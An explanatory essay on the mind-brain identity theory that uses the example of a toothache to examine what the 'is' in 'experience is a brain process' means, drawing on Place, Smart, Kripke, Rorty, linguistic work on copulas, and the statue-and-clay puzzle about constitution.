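# Is experience a brain process? What "is" means in identity theories of mind

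## What the claim says and what it does not

The mind–brain identity theory is the view that conscious experiences are processes in the brain. An experience is a conscious episode that feels some way to the person who has it, such as a pain, an itch or the taste of an orange. Hardly anyone doubts that experiences depend on the brain, since a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head can stop them. Identity theorists go further and deny that a pain is a second thing that brain activity causes or brings with it. Experiences "just are brain processes, not merely correlated with brain processes", as J. J. C. Smart, one of the theory's founders, puts it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*.

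If identity theorists are right, a complete physical description of a person covers all of that person's experiences, even if it describes them in unfamiliar words. Such a description would miss experiences if they were something over and above what goes on in the body.

Identity theorists defend the sentence "this experience is a process in my brain". People sometimes put the view as "my experience is my brain", but no identity theorist defends that sentence word for word. A brain is an organ that weighs about fifty ounces (1.4 kilograms) and is in the skull even during dreamless sleep, whereas a toothache starts, gets worse and stops. Smart remarks that we would hardly say "Her mind weighs fifty ounces", and takes the theory to be about the processes, and perhaps the states, of mind and brain.

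The identity claim is about what experiences are, not what words mean. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) says that in so far as someone who speaks of an ache is reporting a process, the process "happens to be a brain process". The speaker need not know this. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place even calls it "manifestly false" that statements about consciousness are statements about brain processes, because people can describe their sensations without knowing that they have a brain. Identity theorists also do not hold that every brain process is an experience, since many, such as those that keep a person breathing, are not felt.

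Some philosophers take a halfway position. They agree that experiences are brain processes but add that these processes have non-physical properties, which account for how the experiences feel. Smart counts denying such properties as part of the identity theory.

### A toothache at noon

Suppose Ruth has an inflamed tooth. It begins to ache at noon on Tuesday, throbs for ten minutes, and then stops hurting. Philosophers sort the things in a story like this into categories, and an identity claim can be true only if the two things it identifies belong to the same category.

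| Category | What belongs to it | In the story | In the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A thing that lasts through time and can change | Ruth | Ruth's brain |
| Event | Something that happens at a time | The ache's starting at noon | Certain neurons' starting to fire |
| Process | A series of events, with earlier and later stages | Ten minutes of throbbing pain | Ten minutes of neural activity |
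| State | A condition that something is in at a time | Ruth's being in pain at 12:05 | Her brain's being active in a certain way at 12:05 |
| Property | A feature that many things can have | Being in pain | Being active in that way |

"My experience is my brain" is mistaken because it equates a process with an object. Ordinary grammar encourages this mistake, since "Ruth has a toothache" looks just like "Ruth has a filling", and a filling is an object that a dentist can find and remove. If the toothache were an object too, it would be fair to ask where in her head it is and what shape it has. The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed a way to avoid such questions in 1965. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, he identified my having a certain sensation with my body's being in a certain physical state. Both go on in the same place, which is wherever I am. Opponents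 of the theory did not find this appealing, but it shows how much of the puzzle can come from treating a pain as an object.

Writers on the subject are less strict about the difference between processes, events and states. Place and Smart write of brain processes and others of brain states, but the choice doesn't affect most of the arguments. Philosophers do disagree about what an event is, and that dispute affects what it takes for two events to be one. Properties need to be kept separate, because a claim about properties is more general. If being in pain is having a certain kind of neural activity, that is true of everyone who has ever been in pain. The claim that Ruth's ten minutes of pain were ten minutes of neural activity is only about one episode on one Tuesday.

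### Types and tokens

The sentence "the dog chased the cat" has five words if we count every occurrence, but four if we count "the" only once. Philosophers call the particular occurrences word tokens and the kinds they belong to word types.

We can count experiences in the same two ways. If Ruth's tooth aches on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, she has had two tokens of one type, toothache. A token identity theorist holds that each particular experience is a particular physical event. On this view, Tuesday's ache was one stretch of activity in Ruth's brain and Wednesday's was another, but the two need not belong to the same neuroscientific kind. A type identity theorist holds that toothache is a kind of brain process. If so, a process of that kind occurs whenever, and only when, someone has a toothache.

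The type claim is the stronger of the two. If two kinds are the same, every instance of one is an instance of the other. But as the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1974, the reverse does not follow. For example, every "the" on a printed page is a patch of ink, but the word "the" is not a kind of ink patch, because it can also be written in chalk or shown on a screen.

Place notes that his best-known everyday comparison, "his table is an old packing case", is about one table, whereas "consciousness is a process in the brain" is about all states of consciousness. But a general claim need not be a type claim. Someone could hold that every experience is some brain process without holding that all toothaches are the same sort of process. That would be token identity for every experience. Place and Smart seem to have meant the stronger type claim. The summary of Place's paper refers to identifying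 consciousness with "a given pattern of brain activity", and Smart writes of a "brain process of sort X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both among the first type identity theorists.

### Persons, pains and kinds of pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, one of the most influential critiques of the theory, Kripke (1980) separates three kinds of identification made by identity theorists. The first identifies a person with his or her body. The second identifies a particular sensation with a particular brain state, such as Jones's pain at 06:00 with the stimulation of Jones's C-fibres at that time. The third identifies a type of mental state with a type of physical state, such as pain with the stimulation of C-fibres. Kripke sees no obvious bar to accepting some of these and rejecting others, and observes that some philosophers accept that particular sensations are identical with particular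 brain states but deny that the types could be identical.

"I am my brain" is a claim about what a person is, like "I am my body", except that it picks out one organ instead of the whole body. Anyone who accepts it about Ruth should also accept that she weighs fifty ounces and that her eyes are not part of her. The claim that her toothache is a brain process has no such consequences, just as the fact that her digestion is a process in her gut does not imply that she is a gut. Conversely, a philosopher could think that Ruth is her brain and still think that her pains are non-physical events that her brain causes.

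Kripke's C-fibres appear throughout the literature, but their firing is, taken literally, the wrong candidate for the brain process identical to pain. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, C-fibres are nerve fibres without an insulating myelin sheath, and they carry signals of temperature, burning pain and itch from the periphery of the body to the spinal cord. (Those in the teeth join the nervous system higher up, at the brainstem.) In a tooth they lie mostly in the pulp, as *Tooth Pulp Afferents and Transient Receptor Potential (TRP) Ion Channels*, a review of dental pain, describes; a different group, the Aδ fibres, accounts for the sharp pain of drilling. So Ruth's C-fibres fire largely in her tooth and along the nerve, before the brain process that an identity theorist would normally identify with her ache. *Symptomatic irreversible pulpitis and other orofacial pain*, a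 clinical article, similarly separates nociception, the signalling of actual or possible damage, from the pain that the brain then produces.

Kripke admits to knowing "virtually nothing about C-fibers" and says that any other suitable term would do in their place. Puccetti (1977) had already objected to the habit of citing C-fibres in the title of a short note, *The Great C-Fiber Myth*. In *Closing the Gap on Pain*, Polger and Sufka (2004) usefully recommend reading "C-fiber" in most philosophical texts as a placeholder for some future neuroscientific account, a "neural process Φ". They add that pointing out that not all pains are C-fibre firings does not remove the philosophical problem. That seems right, since Kripke's questions arise for whatever process takes the place of Φ. That process will most likely be much more complicated than the firing of one sort of fibre. Christopher Hill's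 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes pain as apparently correlated with a pattern of activity across several parts of the brain.

The convention still has drawbacks. Writing "C-fibre stimulation" makes it sound as if neuroscientists have found the kind of process type identity theory requires, one that occurs in all pains and in nothing else. It also implies that the process lies wholly in the brain. The philosopher Aranyosi disputes this, arguing that activity in the peripheral fibres is part of a pain and not merely one of its causes. This is a minority view, but if it were correct, we would have to replace "brain process" with the broader "process in the nervous system".

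### How the theory arose

Materialism about the mind is much older than the identity theory. Hobbes held a version of it in the seventeenth century and d'Holbach in the eighteenth. In the nineteenth, Karl Vogt said that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile. Smart calls this remark preposterous. It is also not a claim of identity, since bile is distinct from the liver that makes it.

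By the middle of the twentieth century, the main choice was between dualism and behaviourism. Dualists held that experiences are something over and above anything physical. Descartes gave the classic argument that the mind could exist without the body, so the two are distinct. Behaviourists held that talk about the mind is talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. In Place's illustration, an itch is a temporary propensity to scratch. On a related view, which Smart found in Wittgenstein, Ruth's "my tooth aches" is a sophisticated sort of wince rather than a report of anything.

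Behaviourism seemed to leave out how pain feels. Feigl (1958), in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, imagines a doctor asking about a pain in the chest. The doctor can be a behaviourist and test for the pain from outside, but the patient has the pain and can report it from direct experience. Place, a psychologist and philosopher then at Oxford, thought the behaviourists broadly right about knowing, believing and wanting, but found an "intractable residue" of concepts to do with sensation, imagery and how things look and feel, which required some account of inner processes. He argued that accepting inner processes does not commit anyone to dualism, because they might be brain processes. He called the claim that they are brain processes "a reasonable scientific hypothesis", on a par with the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges.

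Place's paper came out of discussions at the University of Adelaide with C. B. Martin and Smart, who was then a behaviourist. Unable to refute Place, Smart changed his mind. In his 1959 paper, he answers a series of objections and insists that the "is" in "sensations are brain processes" expresses strict identity, one and the same thing. Science seemed to be finding nothing in the world except ever more complex arrangements of physical parts, and he found it "frankly unbelievable" that consciousness was the single exception. Laws linking sensations to whole configurations of billions of neurons would be unlike any basic laws that scientists had found, and would leave sensations outside the rest of science. Smart called such items "nomological danglers", a name he borrowed from Feigl. To avoid them, Feigl held that the terms for experiences and the terms for the corresponding brain processes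 differ in sense but refer to the same thing.

Smart is right to concede that this part of the argument is "largely a confession of faith". He and Place mainly set out to show that nothing in logic or language rules the identity out. A reader could accept all their replies and still want a reason to think the identity holds. The theory at this stage covered only sensations and the like. In 1968 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong extended it to all mental states, including beliefs and desires.

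### How many philosophers accept it

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran its latest survey in 2020. One question was which view of consciousness respondents accept or lean towards, and 1,020 philosophers answered it. They could choose more than one view, so the *Survey Results* give two figures for each view.

| View | In brief | Chose it | Chose only it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | A mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of | 33% | 30% |
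| Dualism | Experiences are something over and above the physical | 22% | 20% |
| Identity theory | Experiences are brain processes | 13% | 11% |
| Panpsychism | Consciousness, or something like it, is present in the basic constituents of matter | 8% | 6% |
| Eliminativism | Consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, does not exist | 5% | 4% |

The remaining 29% did not choose exactly one of the five. On a broader question about the mind, 52% of 1,733 respondents favoured physicalism (the view that everything is physical or nothing over and above the physical), and 32% favoured non-physicalism. So most physicalists in the profession do not call themselves identity theorists.

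The 13% probably measures support for type identity, because most philosophers will take "identity theory" to mean that when it is listed beside "functionalism". Functionalists usually deny that toothache, the kind, is a kind of brain process, because they think a creature with a very different brain, or with no brain, could have a toothache too. But a functionalist can agree that Ruth's toothache on Tuesday was a process in her brain. Support for token identity must therefore be higher than 13%, though the question did not offer it as a separate answer.

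## The different meanings of "is"

When an identity theorist says that Ruth's toothache is a process in her brain, the meaning of the claim depends largely on the word "is". Linguists call "is" a copula when it joins a subject to what the speaker says about that subject. English speakers use the copula in at least four ways, and there is a rough test for each.

| Use | Example | What the speaker does | Test |
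|---|---|---|---|
| Predication | "Her hat is red" | Gives a thing a property, or puts it in a kind | Swapping the two sides gives nonsense or a different claim |
| Definition | "A square is an equilateral rectangle" | Explains what a word means | Anyone who denies it contradicts themselves |
| Composition | "Her hat is a bundle of straw tied together with string" | Tells what a thing consists of | "Consists of" can replace "is", and only observation can show that the sentence is true |
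| Identity | "The morning star is the evening star" | Picks out one thing twice | "Is one and the same thing as" can replace "is", and the two sides can change places |

These uses of "is" can overlap. Someone who defines a square as an equilateral rectangle also implies that squares and equilateral rectangles are the same figures. Definition and composition differ in how we find out that a sentence is true, while identity and predication differ in what we assert. So we can state an identity without giving a definition, which is what Place and Smart needed to do.

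### Place's "and nothing else"

Place suspected that philosophers who ruled out "consciousness is a brain process" on logical grounds had confused the "is" of definition with the "is" of composition. The meaning of "pain" does not involve brains, so the sentence is not true by definition, and they concluded that it could not be true at all. Place pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a table could not be an old packing case, since we can suppose without contradiction that someone has a table but no packing case.

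He separates both uses from predication by adding "and nothing else" to a sentence and considering whether the result makes sense. He thinks it does with "A square is an equilateral rectangle" and "His table is an old packing case", but he counts "Toby is 80 years old and nothing else", "Giraffes are tall and nothing else" and "Her hat is red and nothing else" as nonsense. He explains that when the result makes sense, the expressions on both sides of "is" give "an adequate characterization" of what they refer to, whereas "tall" gives only one feature of a giraffe.

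If a hat is a bundle of straw and nothing else, "nothing else" has to exclude other things or ingredients, such as a wire frame under the straw. It can't exclude other properties, because the hat can still be red.

Place classes "Red is a colour" as a definition, alongside the sentence about squares, but it belongs with predication because it puts red in a kind. It passes his test in that "Red is a colour and nothing else" sounds acceptable, since it could mean that red is not also a shape or a smell. But it doesn't fit his explanation of why sentences pass, because "a colour" applies equally well to blue and so is not an adequate characterization of red. Place says only that whatever we can describe as red we can also describe as coloured, which does not hold in reverse, and he later calls red a species of colour. The sentence is still true in virtue of what its words mean.

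The test seems to pick out sentences about what sort of thing something is, rather than what it is like. "A whale is a mammal and nothing else" passes too, if it means that whales are not also fish, yet whales are only some of the mammals. So an identity theorist can't rely on the fact that "A toothache is a brain process and nothing else" makes sense. The sentence usefully excludes a non-physical extra, but it would still make sense if toothaches were just one of many sorts of brain process, with nothing more specific in common.

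### Strict identity

Logicians describe identity by the rules it obeys. Everything is identical with itself (reflexivity). If x is identical with y, then y is identical with x (symmetry). If x is identical with y, and y with z, then x is identical with z (transitivity). Identity also obeys Leibniz's law, the principle that if x is y, whatever is true of x is true of y. In modern symbols, the formula that Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, gives for strict identity is

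∀x∀y [x = y → ∀F (Fx ↔ Fy)]

If x is y, then x and y have all the same properties. Symmetry follows from this law and reflexivity. Suppose that x is y. Since x has the property of being identical with x, y must have that property too, so y is identical with x.

Predication does not obey these rules. Tallness is not itself tall. From "Her hat is red" we cannot infer that red is her hat. And although her hat is red and red is a colour, her hat is not a colour. Treating "Red is a colour" as an identity would have even worse results. Blue is a colour too, so by symmetry and transitivity red would be blue. (Some chains of predications do hold. If Rex is a dog and dogs are animals, Rex is an animal, but only because the second premise is about every dog.)

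Identity is symmetric, and this matters for how we understand the theory. If Ruth's toothache is identical with process N, the activity in her brain from noon to 12:10, then N is identical with her toothache, and N hurts just as much as the toothache does. The theory therefore adds as much to our description of the brain as people tend to think it takes away from the toothache.

Smart says that he means "is" in this strict sense, as in "7 is identical with the smallest prime number greater than 5". Both expressions refer to the same number. He thought the identity of sensations with brain processes was the same relation, although he took it to be contingent and his example is a necessary truth.

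Smart distinguishes strict identity from two looser relations. One is continuity in space or time. A flash of lightning is an electric discharge, not something that occurs next to one or just before it. The other is what we mean when we say that a successful general is the same person as the small boy who stole the apples. Smart thinks of a person as an object spread out in time as well as in space, with the boy and the general as earlier and later slices. The slices are not identical with each other, but the whole object that has the boy as an early slice is strictly identical with the whole object that has the general as a late one. Similarly, we can say that the throb at 12:01 and the throb at 12:09 are "the same toothache", though they are different parts of it. The identity theory identifies the whole ten minutes of pain with the whole of N, or parts of the pain with the matching parts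 of N.

Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, takes "strict" to rule out two more readings: that sensations have brain processes as parts, and that sensations and brain processes merely occupy the same place at the same time. Exact likeness is not enough for strict identity either. In a later survey, *Identity Theories*, Place imagines having four coins in each trouser pocket. The pockets hold the same number of coins but not the same coins. Similarly, two toothaches could feel exactly alike and still be separate toothaches.

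Correlation is not identity either, since it requires two things. Smart says we can correlate footprints with burglars, but not the burglar Bill Sikes with Bill Sikes. This makes it awkward to call the brain activity that accompanies pain its "correlate" and then say that it is the pain.

Smart also says that sensations are "nothing over and above" brain processes. That phrase is weaker than strict identity. He says that nations are nothing over and above citizens, for example, but no nation is identical with a citizen, and a nation can outlive all its present citizens. (He uses the comparison only to show that we can talk about nations and citizens in very different ways without adding anything to the world.) The difference between the two claims helps to explain why most physicalists do not call themselves identity theorists. Polger observes that the weaker claim is now commonplace among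 them.

### How an identity can be informative

An identity statement can tell us something new, even though identity is a relation that a thing has only to itself. "Venus is Venus" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. The German logician Gottlob Frege explained this difference by separating an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but the first presents it as a bright body that appears before sunrise and the second as one that appears after sunset. Someone can understand both expressions without knowing that they refer to the same planet.

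Smart uses this example against the objection that even an illiterate peasant can talk about aches and pains while knowing nothing of the brain. He imagines a nation of late risers who have never seen the morning star. When they talk about the evening star, they are still talking about the planet others call the morning star. A critic might reply that the planet in the evening is only a later slice of the planet in the morning, as the general is of the boy. Smart therefore makes the late risers New Zealanders and the early risers Englishmen, so that what one group describes as the evening star can be the same slice of the planet that the other describes as the morning star.

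He suspects that some of his opponents assumed the "Fido"–Fido theory, on which a word's meaning is the thing it names, as "Fido" names the dog Fido. If that theory were true, two expressions with different meanings could never name the same thing. The identity theory would then be false, because "sensation" and "brain process" differ in meaning. But the "Fido"–Fido theory is wrong, as the case of Venus shows.

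What people know is also a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same thing. Polger describes reports of belief and knowledge as "opaque", meaning that replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true report false. If Ruth knows that her tooth aches but doesn't know that process N is going on, it doesn't follow that the ache and N are different things.

In *Identity Theories*, Place says that a sentence of the form "x = x" is not an identity statement on the model he shared with Smart and Feigl, because the model requires two different names or descriptions that refer to the same individual. This is reasonable as a remark about which sentences are worth saying, but it would be a mistake as an account of identity itself, because Venus was identical with itself before anyone named it.

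Two terms that differ in sense can still refer to the same thing, but the difference is no evidence that they do. "The footprint" and "the burglar" also differ in sense, and they refer to different things. To support the theory, someone has to show that "Ruth's toothache" and "process N" refer to the same thing, as the two names of Venus do.

### "To be F is to be G"

Venus and Ruth's toothache on Tuesday are particular things. Type identity theorists also make a claim about toothache in general, which they can express as "To have a toothache is to be in brain state R". Dorr (2016), in *To Be F Is To Be G*, studies sentences of this form, such as "To be a vixen is to be a female fox". We can't check all such sentences just by thinking about what the words mean. Scientists needed experiments to find out that to be a hydrogen atom is to be an atom with a single proton in its nucleus.

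The form alone doesn't guarantee an identity. "To be a teacher is to be forever an optimist" is clearly meant differently, and "To be red is to be coloured" has a true reading although "To be coloured is to be red" does not. Dorr gives several signs of the identity reading:

- It comes out more clearly if we stress "is" or write "just is".
- We can rephrase the sentence as "Being F and being G are the same".
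- The sentence is necessarily true if it is true at all.
- It implies that, necessarily, all and only F things are G.
- It gives a satisfying explanation of why this is so.

He treats "is" here as very similar to the "is" in "Hesperus is Phosphorus" (the Greek names for the evening and morning star), but he does not want to read the sentences as being about objects called properties. One reason is that the grammar differs. We can say "I hope to be an astronaut" but not "I hope the property of being an astronaut". A philosopher who thinks that, strictly speaking, properties don't exist could therefore still accept that to have a toothache is to be in brain state R.

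According to Dorr, who once thought otherwise, these sentences are symmetric too. He says "To be a female fox is to be a vixen" sounds odd only because listeners expect "To be F is to be G" to explain what it is to be F, and "a vixen" doesn't help someone who wants to know what a female fox is. The same explanation would cover "To be in brain state R is to have a toothache", which sounds stranger than the reverse but which a type identity theorist has to accept.

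In *Absolute Generality Reconsidered*, Rayo explains "just is" as "there is no difference between". For example, Susan's being a sibling just is her sharing a parent with someone. In Rayo's picture, once God had made Susan share a parent with someone, there was nothing more to do to make her a sibling. Rayo's example labeled "Physicalism" is that for a certain mental state to occur just is for a certain brain state to occur and the environment to be a certain way. In *Grounding, Essence, and Identity*, Correia and Skiles describe the notion in Dorr's and Rayo's work as a generalized form of identity.

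Rayo thinks that this kind of physicalism is the dominant view among philosophers. That seems to conflict with the PhilPapers survey, in which 13% chose the identity theory. The difference may be partly because Rayo requires less for a "just is" sentence to be true than type identity theorists require for an "is" sentence. According to Dorr's *The Construction of Logical Space*, a review of Rayo's 2013 book of that title, Rayo accepts a "just is" sentence whenever its two sides are necessarily equivalent. By this standard, someone who thinks that different brain states could each amount to a toothache can say that to have a toothache just is to be in brain state R, or brain state S, or any of the other states on a long list. Functionalists who reject type identity could agree with that.

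Rayo also recommends weighing the advantages and disadvantages of accepting such a sentence. If we accept that to have a sensation of red just is to be in brain state R, we no longer need to explain why people in R have that sensation and not another. But we can also no longer reason about possible situations in which someone is in R without having it. Dorr objects that the advantage is too easy to get, because accepting any sentence removes the questions that assume it is false. This is a good objection. Declaring that pain just is a brain state would make "Why does this brain state hurt?" an odd question, but we would need some other reason to believe it.

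Rayo would reply that it makes no sense to ask whether a "just is" sentence is true independently of a community's aims. Few identity theorists would want to defend their theory this way, because they think it describes what was going on in Ruth at noon on Tuesday, and that its truth should not depend on which way of talking suits us.

### Identity and elimination

People often say that a toothache is "nothing but" a brain process, which can sound like a denial that there are toothaches. Rorty defended a theory that comes close to this denial. He began with a dilemma that critics had raised. If sensations are strictly identical with brain processes, Leibniz's law seems to imply that some brain processes are nagging, or that after-images are publicly observable. If they are not strictly identical, it is unclear how the relation is more than a correlation. Smart kept strict identity and argued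 that ordinary reports of sensations leave open what sort of thing they report. Rorty chose what he called the "disappearance" form of the theory. Scientists once explained heat by a substance, caloric fluid, and now explain it by the motion of molecules. We can say that what people called "a quantity of caloric fluid" is a certain amount of molecular energy, without implying that caloric fluid exists. Rorty thought we might similarly come to say that what people called "sensations" are brain processes, without implying that sensations exist.

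Rorty's main comparison is with demons. He imagines a tribe that believes each disease has its own demon. Witch-doctors who have eaten sacred mushrooms see a fat red demon near anyone with pneumonia, and they give the patient a mould that they believe the demon dislikes. The tribe's predictions may all come true. A clever witch-doctor could even accept modern medicine and say that it has only shown demons to be correlated with germs. Rorty replies that germs and hallucinations explain everything more simply, and that this is an excellent reason to say there are no demons. In the same way, scientists of the future might ask people to say "My C-fibers are firing" instead of "I'm in pain".

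Rorty recognises that the cases of demons and sensations differ. Germs have replaced demons as the cause of disease, and hallucinations have replaced them as what witch-doctors report, so there is no one thing that people were calling "demons". Brain processes could replace sensations both as causes and as what people report, so we would naturally say that sensations had turned out to be brain processes, not that there were none. But he thinks the practical result is the same, because in both cases we could stop using the old word to refer to anything and still describe and predict just as well. In his view, we still say that there are tables, and not just clouds of molecules, only because dropping the word would be extremely inconvenient. He expects words for sensations to survive for the same reason.

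This argument is mistaken because a word we don't need can still refer to something. Astronomers could drop "the morning star" and use only "Venus", but the morning star would still exist. Demons are different because the witch-doctors' descriptions were badly wrong. They said there was a fat red creature beside the patient, and there wasn't one. Ruth says that her tooth aches, and if the identity theory is true, she is right. In that case her toothache is process N, and since process N occurred at noon, so did her toothache. An eliminativist about toothaches has to deny that conclusion, so no one can consistently hold both views about the same ache.

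Rorty later gave up both the reductive and eliminative versions of identity theory. In a passage from *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, quoted at the start of *After Metaphysics*, he dismissed them as "merely awkward attempts" to put a natural reaction into philosophical jargon. He recommended abandoning the notion of mind–body identity too.

### What grammar leaves open

Linguists have their own classification of sentences with "is". It goes back to work by Higgins in 1973, and Heycock (2025), in *Appositives and the limits of predication*, illustrates it with examples like these:

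| Type | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Predicational | "Anke is an asset" | Describes or classifies the subject |
| Specificational | "The culprit is Anke" | Supplies who or what fits a description |
| Equative | "Richard Bachmann is Stephen King" | Equates two people or things |
| Identificational | "This is my friend Louise" | Tells the hearer who or what "this" or "that" is |

One sign of a predicational sentence is that its two parts can stand together without "is", as in "I consider Anke an asset". The two parts of an equative usually can't. For example, Heycock marks "With Richard Bachmann Stephen King, we only need to set one place" as ungrammatical. By this test, the usual statement of the identity theory is predicational, since "I consider Ruth's toothache a brain process" is grammatical.

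For a particular toothache, the difference between classification and identity hardly matters. If Anke is an asset, then Anke is identical to an asset, namely Anke. Likewise, if Ruth's toothache belongs to the class of brain processes, then it is identical to some brain process. Token identity therefore follows from the classification, unless "is a" means only that the toothache consists of a brain process.

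"Toothache is a brain process" has the same form as "Red is a colour", so it only classifies toothaches as brain processes. A type identity theorist has to name the kind of brain process and claim that toothache is identical to that kind. Place's title question, "Is consciousness a brain process?", is therefore too weak to express the type claim.

Some linguists doubt that there are any real equatives. Andrea Moro has argued that one of the two noun phrases always works as a predicate, even in "The morning star is the evening star". Part of his evidence is that "John is his cook" can't normally mean that John cooks for himself, although "John is identical to his cook" can. Heycock answers that "his" can refer to John in the right context. If John's cook is excellent but John has taken over the kitchen today, a disappointed guest can say "John is not his cook!" This seems a convincing counterexample.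 But even if Moro were right, philosophers could write "is identical to" instead.

Stassen, in *Zero Copula for Predicate Nominals*, counts 175 languages out of 386 in which speakers can leave out the verb "is" in at least some sentences like "John is a sailor". The Russian for "Moscow is a city" is literally "Moscow city". Stassen warns against assuming that such sentences contain a silent "is". According to Creissels, Bertinetto and Ciucci (2026), in *Non-verbal predication in the world's languages*, even the English "be" adds little beyond tense and similar grammatical information. In "John was a doctor", the noun "doctor" determines what the speaker says about John. They list class membership and identity as separate meanings that such sentences can have. Some languages mark the difference more clearly than English. Thai speakers mostly use *pen* to classify something and *khue* to identify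 it, though either word works in some sentences.

An English speaker who says that a toothache is a brain process may mean that the two are identical, but "is" can also have other meanings. We can find out by asking whether the speaker would also say that the brain process is the toothache, and would accept that whatever is true of one is true of the other, as Leibniz's law implies. Thomas Nagel doubted that knowing the speaker means identity would be enough for us to understand how a mental term and a physical term could refer to one thing. Nor can we tell from the grammar whether the claim is true, since "Lightning is an electric discharge" and "Lightning is a weapon of Zeus" have the same structure.

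## Being made of something and being the same thing

Someone could agree that Ruth's toothache is made of nothing but brain activity and still deny that the toothache is that activity. A clay statue is made only of clay, yet many philosophers think the statue and the clay are two things. Philosophers call the relation between a thing and what it is made of constitution, and they disagree about whether constitution is identity. Place spoke of an "is" of composition, which sounds like constitution, while Smart insisted on strict identity. Saying that the toothache is brain activity "and nothing else" does not help us choose between these views, because both exclude further ingredients.

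### The table and the cloud

"His table is an old packing case" is most naturally read as an identity statement. Suppose a student turns a packing case upside down and eats his meals off it. The case now serves as a table, but no new object has come into existence. The table is the packing case, just as a judge is the same woman who existed before she became a judge. If the student instead broke up the case and nailed the planks together into something with legs, his table would be a new object, made from a packing case that no longer existed.

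Place's other everyday example is "A cloud is a mass of water droplets or other particles in suspension". From a distance a cloud looks like a fleecy mass, but someone inside it finds tiny particles in constant motion and calls it fog or mist. Like the sentence about the table, this one is not true by definition, and Place thinks some fairy stories even imply that clouds are made of dense fibrous tissue. He suggests that because we never make both observations at once, we don't conclude that the cloud and the mass of droplets are two things.

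But the cloud may not be identical to the droplets. A cloud can hang over a mountain all afternoon while droplets form on one side of it and evaporate on the other. If "a mass of droplets" means the particular droplets there at noon, then by Leibniz's law the cloud is not that mass, because those droplets are gone by one o'clock and the cloud is still there. If the phrase means a mass that can gain and lose droplets, the two could be identical.

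This ambiguity did little harm to Place's argument, which was about meanings, but it matters more for a claim of strict identity. Some of the neurons that are active when Ruth's tooth begins to ache may have stopped firing by 12:03, when others have replaced them. In that case, her toothache is not identical to the firing of the first group, but it can still be identical to process N, the whole ten minutes of activity, because N includes the firing of both groups.

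### The statue and the clay

The standard puzzle about constitution concerns a lump of clay, Lumpl, and a statue, Goliath. In the version from *Material Constitution*, a chapter of course notes, Lumpl is in the sculptor's studio by 9 a.m. The sculptor shapes it into Goliath at noon, and at midnight someone squashes the statue, leaving only the clay. Lumpl existed at 10 a.m. and Goliath did not, so by Leibniz's law they are two things.

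It is strange, though, for one pedestal to hold two things made of the same matter. Tiehen's *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* quotes David Lewis's remark that it "reeks of double counting" to distinguish a dishpan from the dishpan-shaped piece of plastic in the same place. Lewis asked why the two together don't weigh twice as much as either one alone. L. A. Paul later turned the question into an argument. If the dishpan and the plastic are distinct and each weighs two pounds, we need to know why the scale doesn't read four pounds.

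We can think of objects as spread out in time, as Smart thought of the boy and the general. Goliath is then the part of Lumpl that runs from noon to midnight. The two are not identical, just as a road is not identical to its last mile, but a road and its last mile don't need twice the tarmac. *Against Strong Pluralism* describes the claim that some things coincide for a while and differ in their histories as "about as uncontentious as anything in philosophy could be". This answer is better than treating the statue like the judge and saying that Lumpl served as a statue for twelve hours. Goliath would then still exist after midnight as a shapeless lump, and most people would say that a squashed statue no longer exists.

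In 1975 Allan Gibbard described a version of the case, quoted in *Modal paradoxes* (2001), in which the statue and the clay have the same history. He makes the top and bottom halves of a clay statue separately and sticks them together, which creates a new statue, Goliath, and a new piece of clay, Lumpl, at the same moment. A day later he smashes the statue, and both cease to exist. Goliath and Lumpl share all their matter at every moment of their existence. They seem to differ only in what could have happened to them. If Gibbard had squeezed the clay into a ball, Lumpl would have survived but Goliath would not.

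Gibbard concluded that Goliath and Lumpl are one thing, but only contingently. Two names x and y stand for contingently identical things if

x = y ∧ ◇(x exists ∧ y exists ∧ x ≠ y)

where ◇ means "it is possible that". To avoid a conflict with Leibniz's law, he argued that whether a thing "could have survived squeezing" depends on whether we are speaking of it as a statue or as a piece of clay. A genuine property belongs to a thing however we refer to it, so "could have survived squeezing" does not express a property that Lumpl has and Goliath lacks. According to *Contingent Identity*, an Oberlin College page on the paper, Gibbard admits that he could not maintain this view if Kripke's theory of proper names were correct. On Kripke's theory, an identity between two named things is necessary if it is true at all.

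Lynne Rudder Baker (1997) uses a similar case to defend the opposite conclusion in *Why Constitution Is Not Identity*. She imagines that the Greek sculptor Myron made his bronze discus thrower, *Discobolus*, by welding two pieces together, and that the statue and the resulting piece of bronze later perished together. Nothing could be *Discobolus* without being a statue, but the piece of bronze could have existed without being one, for example as part of the plumbing in a society without representational art. Baker concludes that the bronze constitutes the statue without being identical to it.

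One objection is that things made of exactly the same atoms can't be of different kinds. Baker replies that something is a statue because of its relations to other things, such as an artist or a practice of making art. *Discobolus* could not exist without such relations, but the piece of bronze could.

Baker argues against Gibbard with the example of a surgeon who removes a bullet from a soldier's shoulder and tells him, "This thing could have killed you." That is true of the bullet whatever we call it, so at least some claims about what could have happened do not depend on a description. But the example doesn't show that claims about surviving a squeeze are also independent of description. Baker accepts that it doesn't refute a narrower principle limited to essential properties, and objects only that Gibbard would need a separate argument for that principle.

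Baker also complains that Gibbard's view makes constitution a matter of luck. Gibbard agrees that an ordinary clay elephant is not identical to its clay, because the clay existed first. He also allows that a person whose body is destroyed at death may have been identical to that body, whereas a person who leaves a corpse was not. Baker finds this difference between people unacceptable, and adds that none of us could know while alive whether we were identical to our bodies. But the result is less strange if objects extend through time as roads extend through space. Two road names might apply to stretches that overlap for ten miles, or to stretches that coincide from end to end. In the second case there is only one road, and it doesn't seem objectionable that this depends on where the stretches end.

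Gibbard and Baker agree about everything that happens to the statue, so no observation could settle their dispute. They disagree about how to understand "could have", and the same issue arises for pains.

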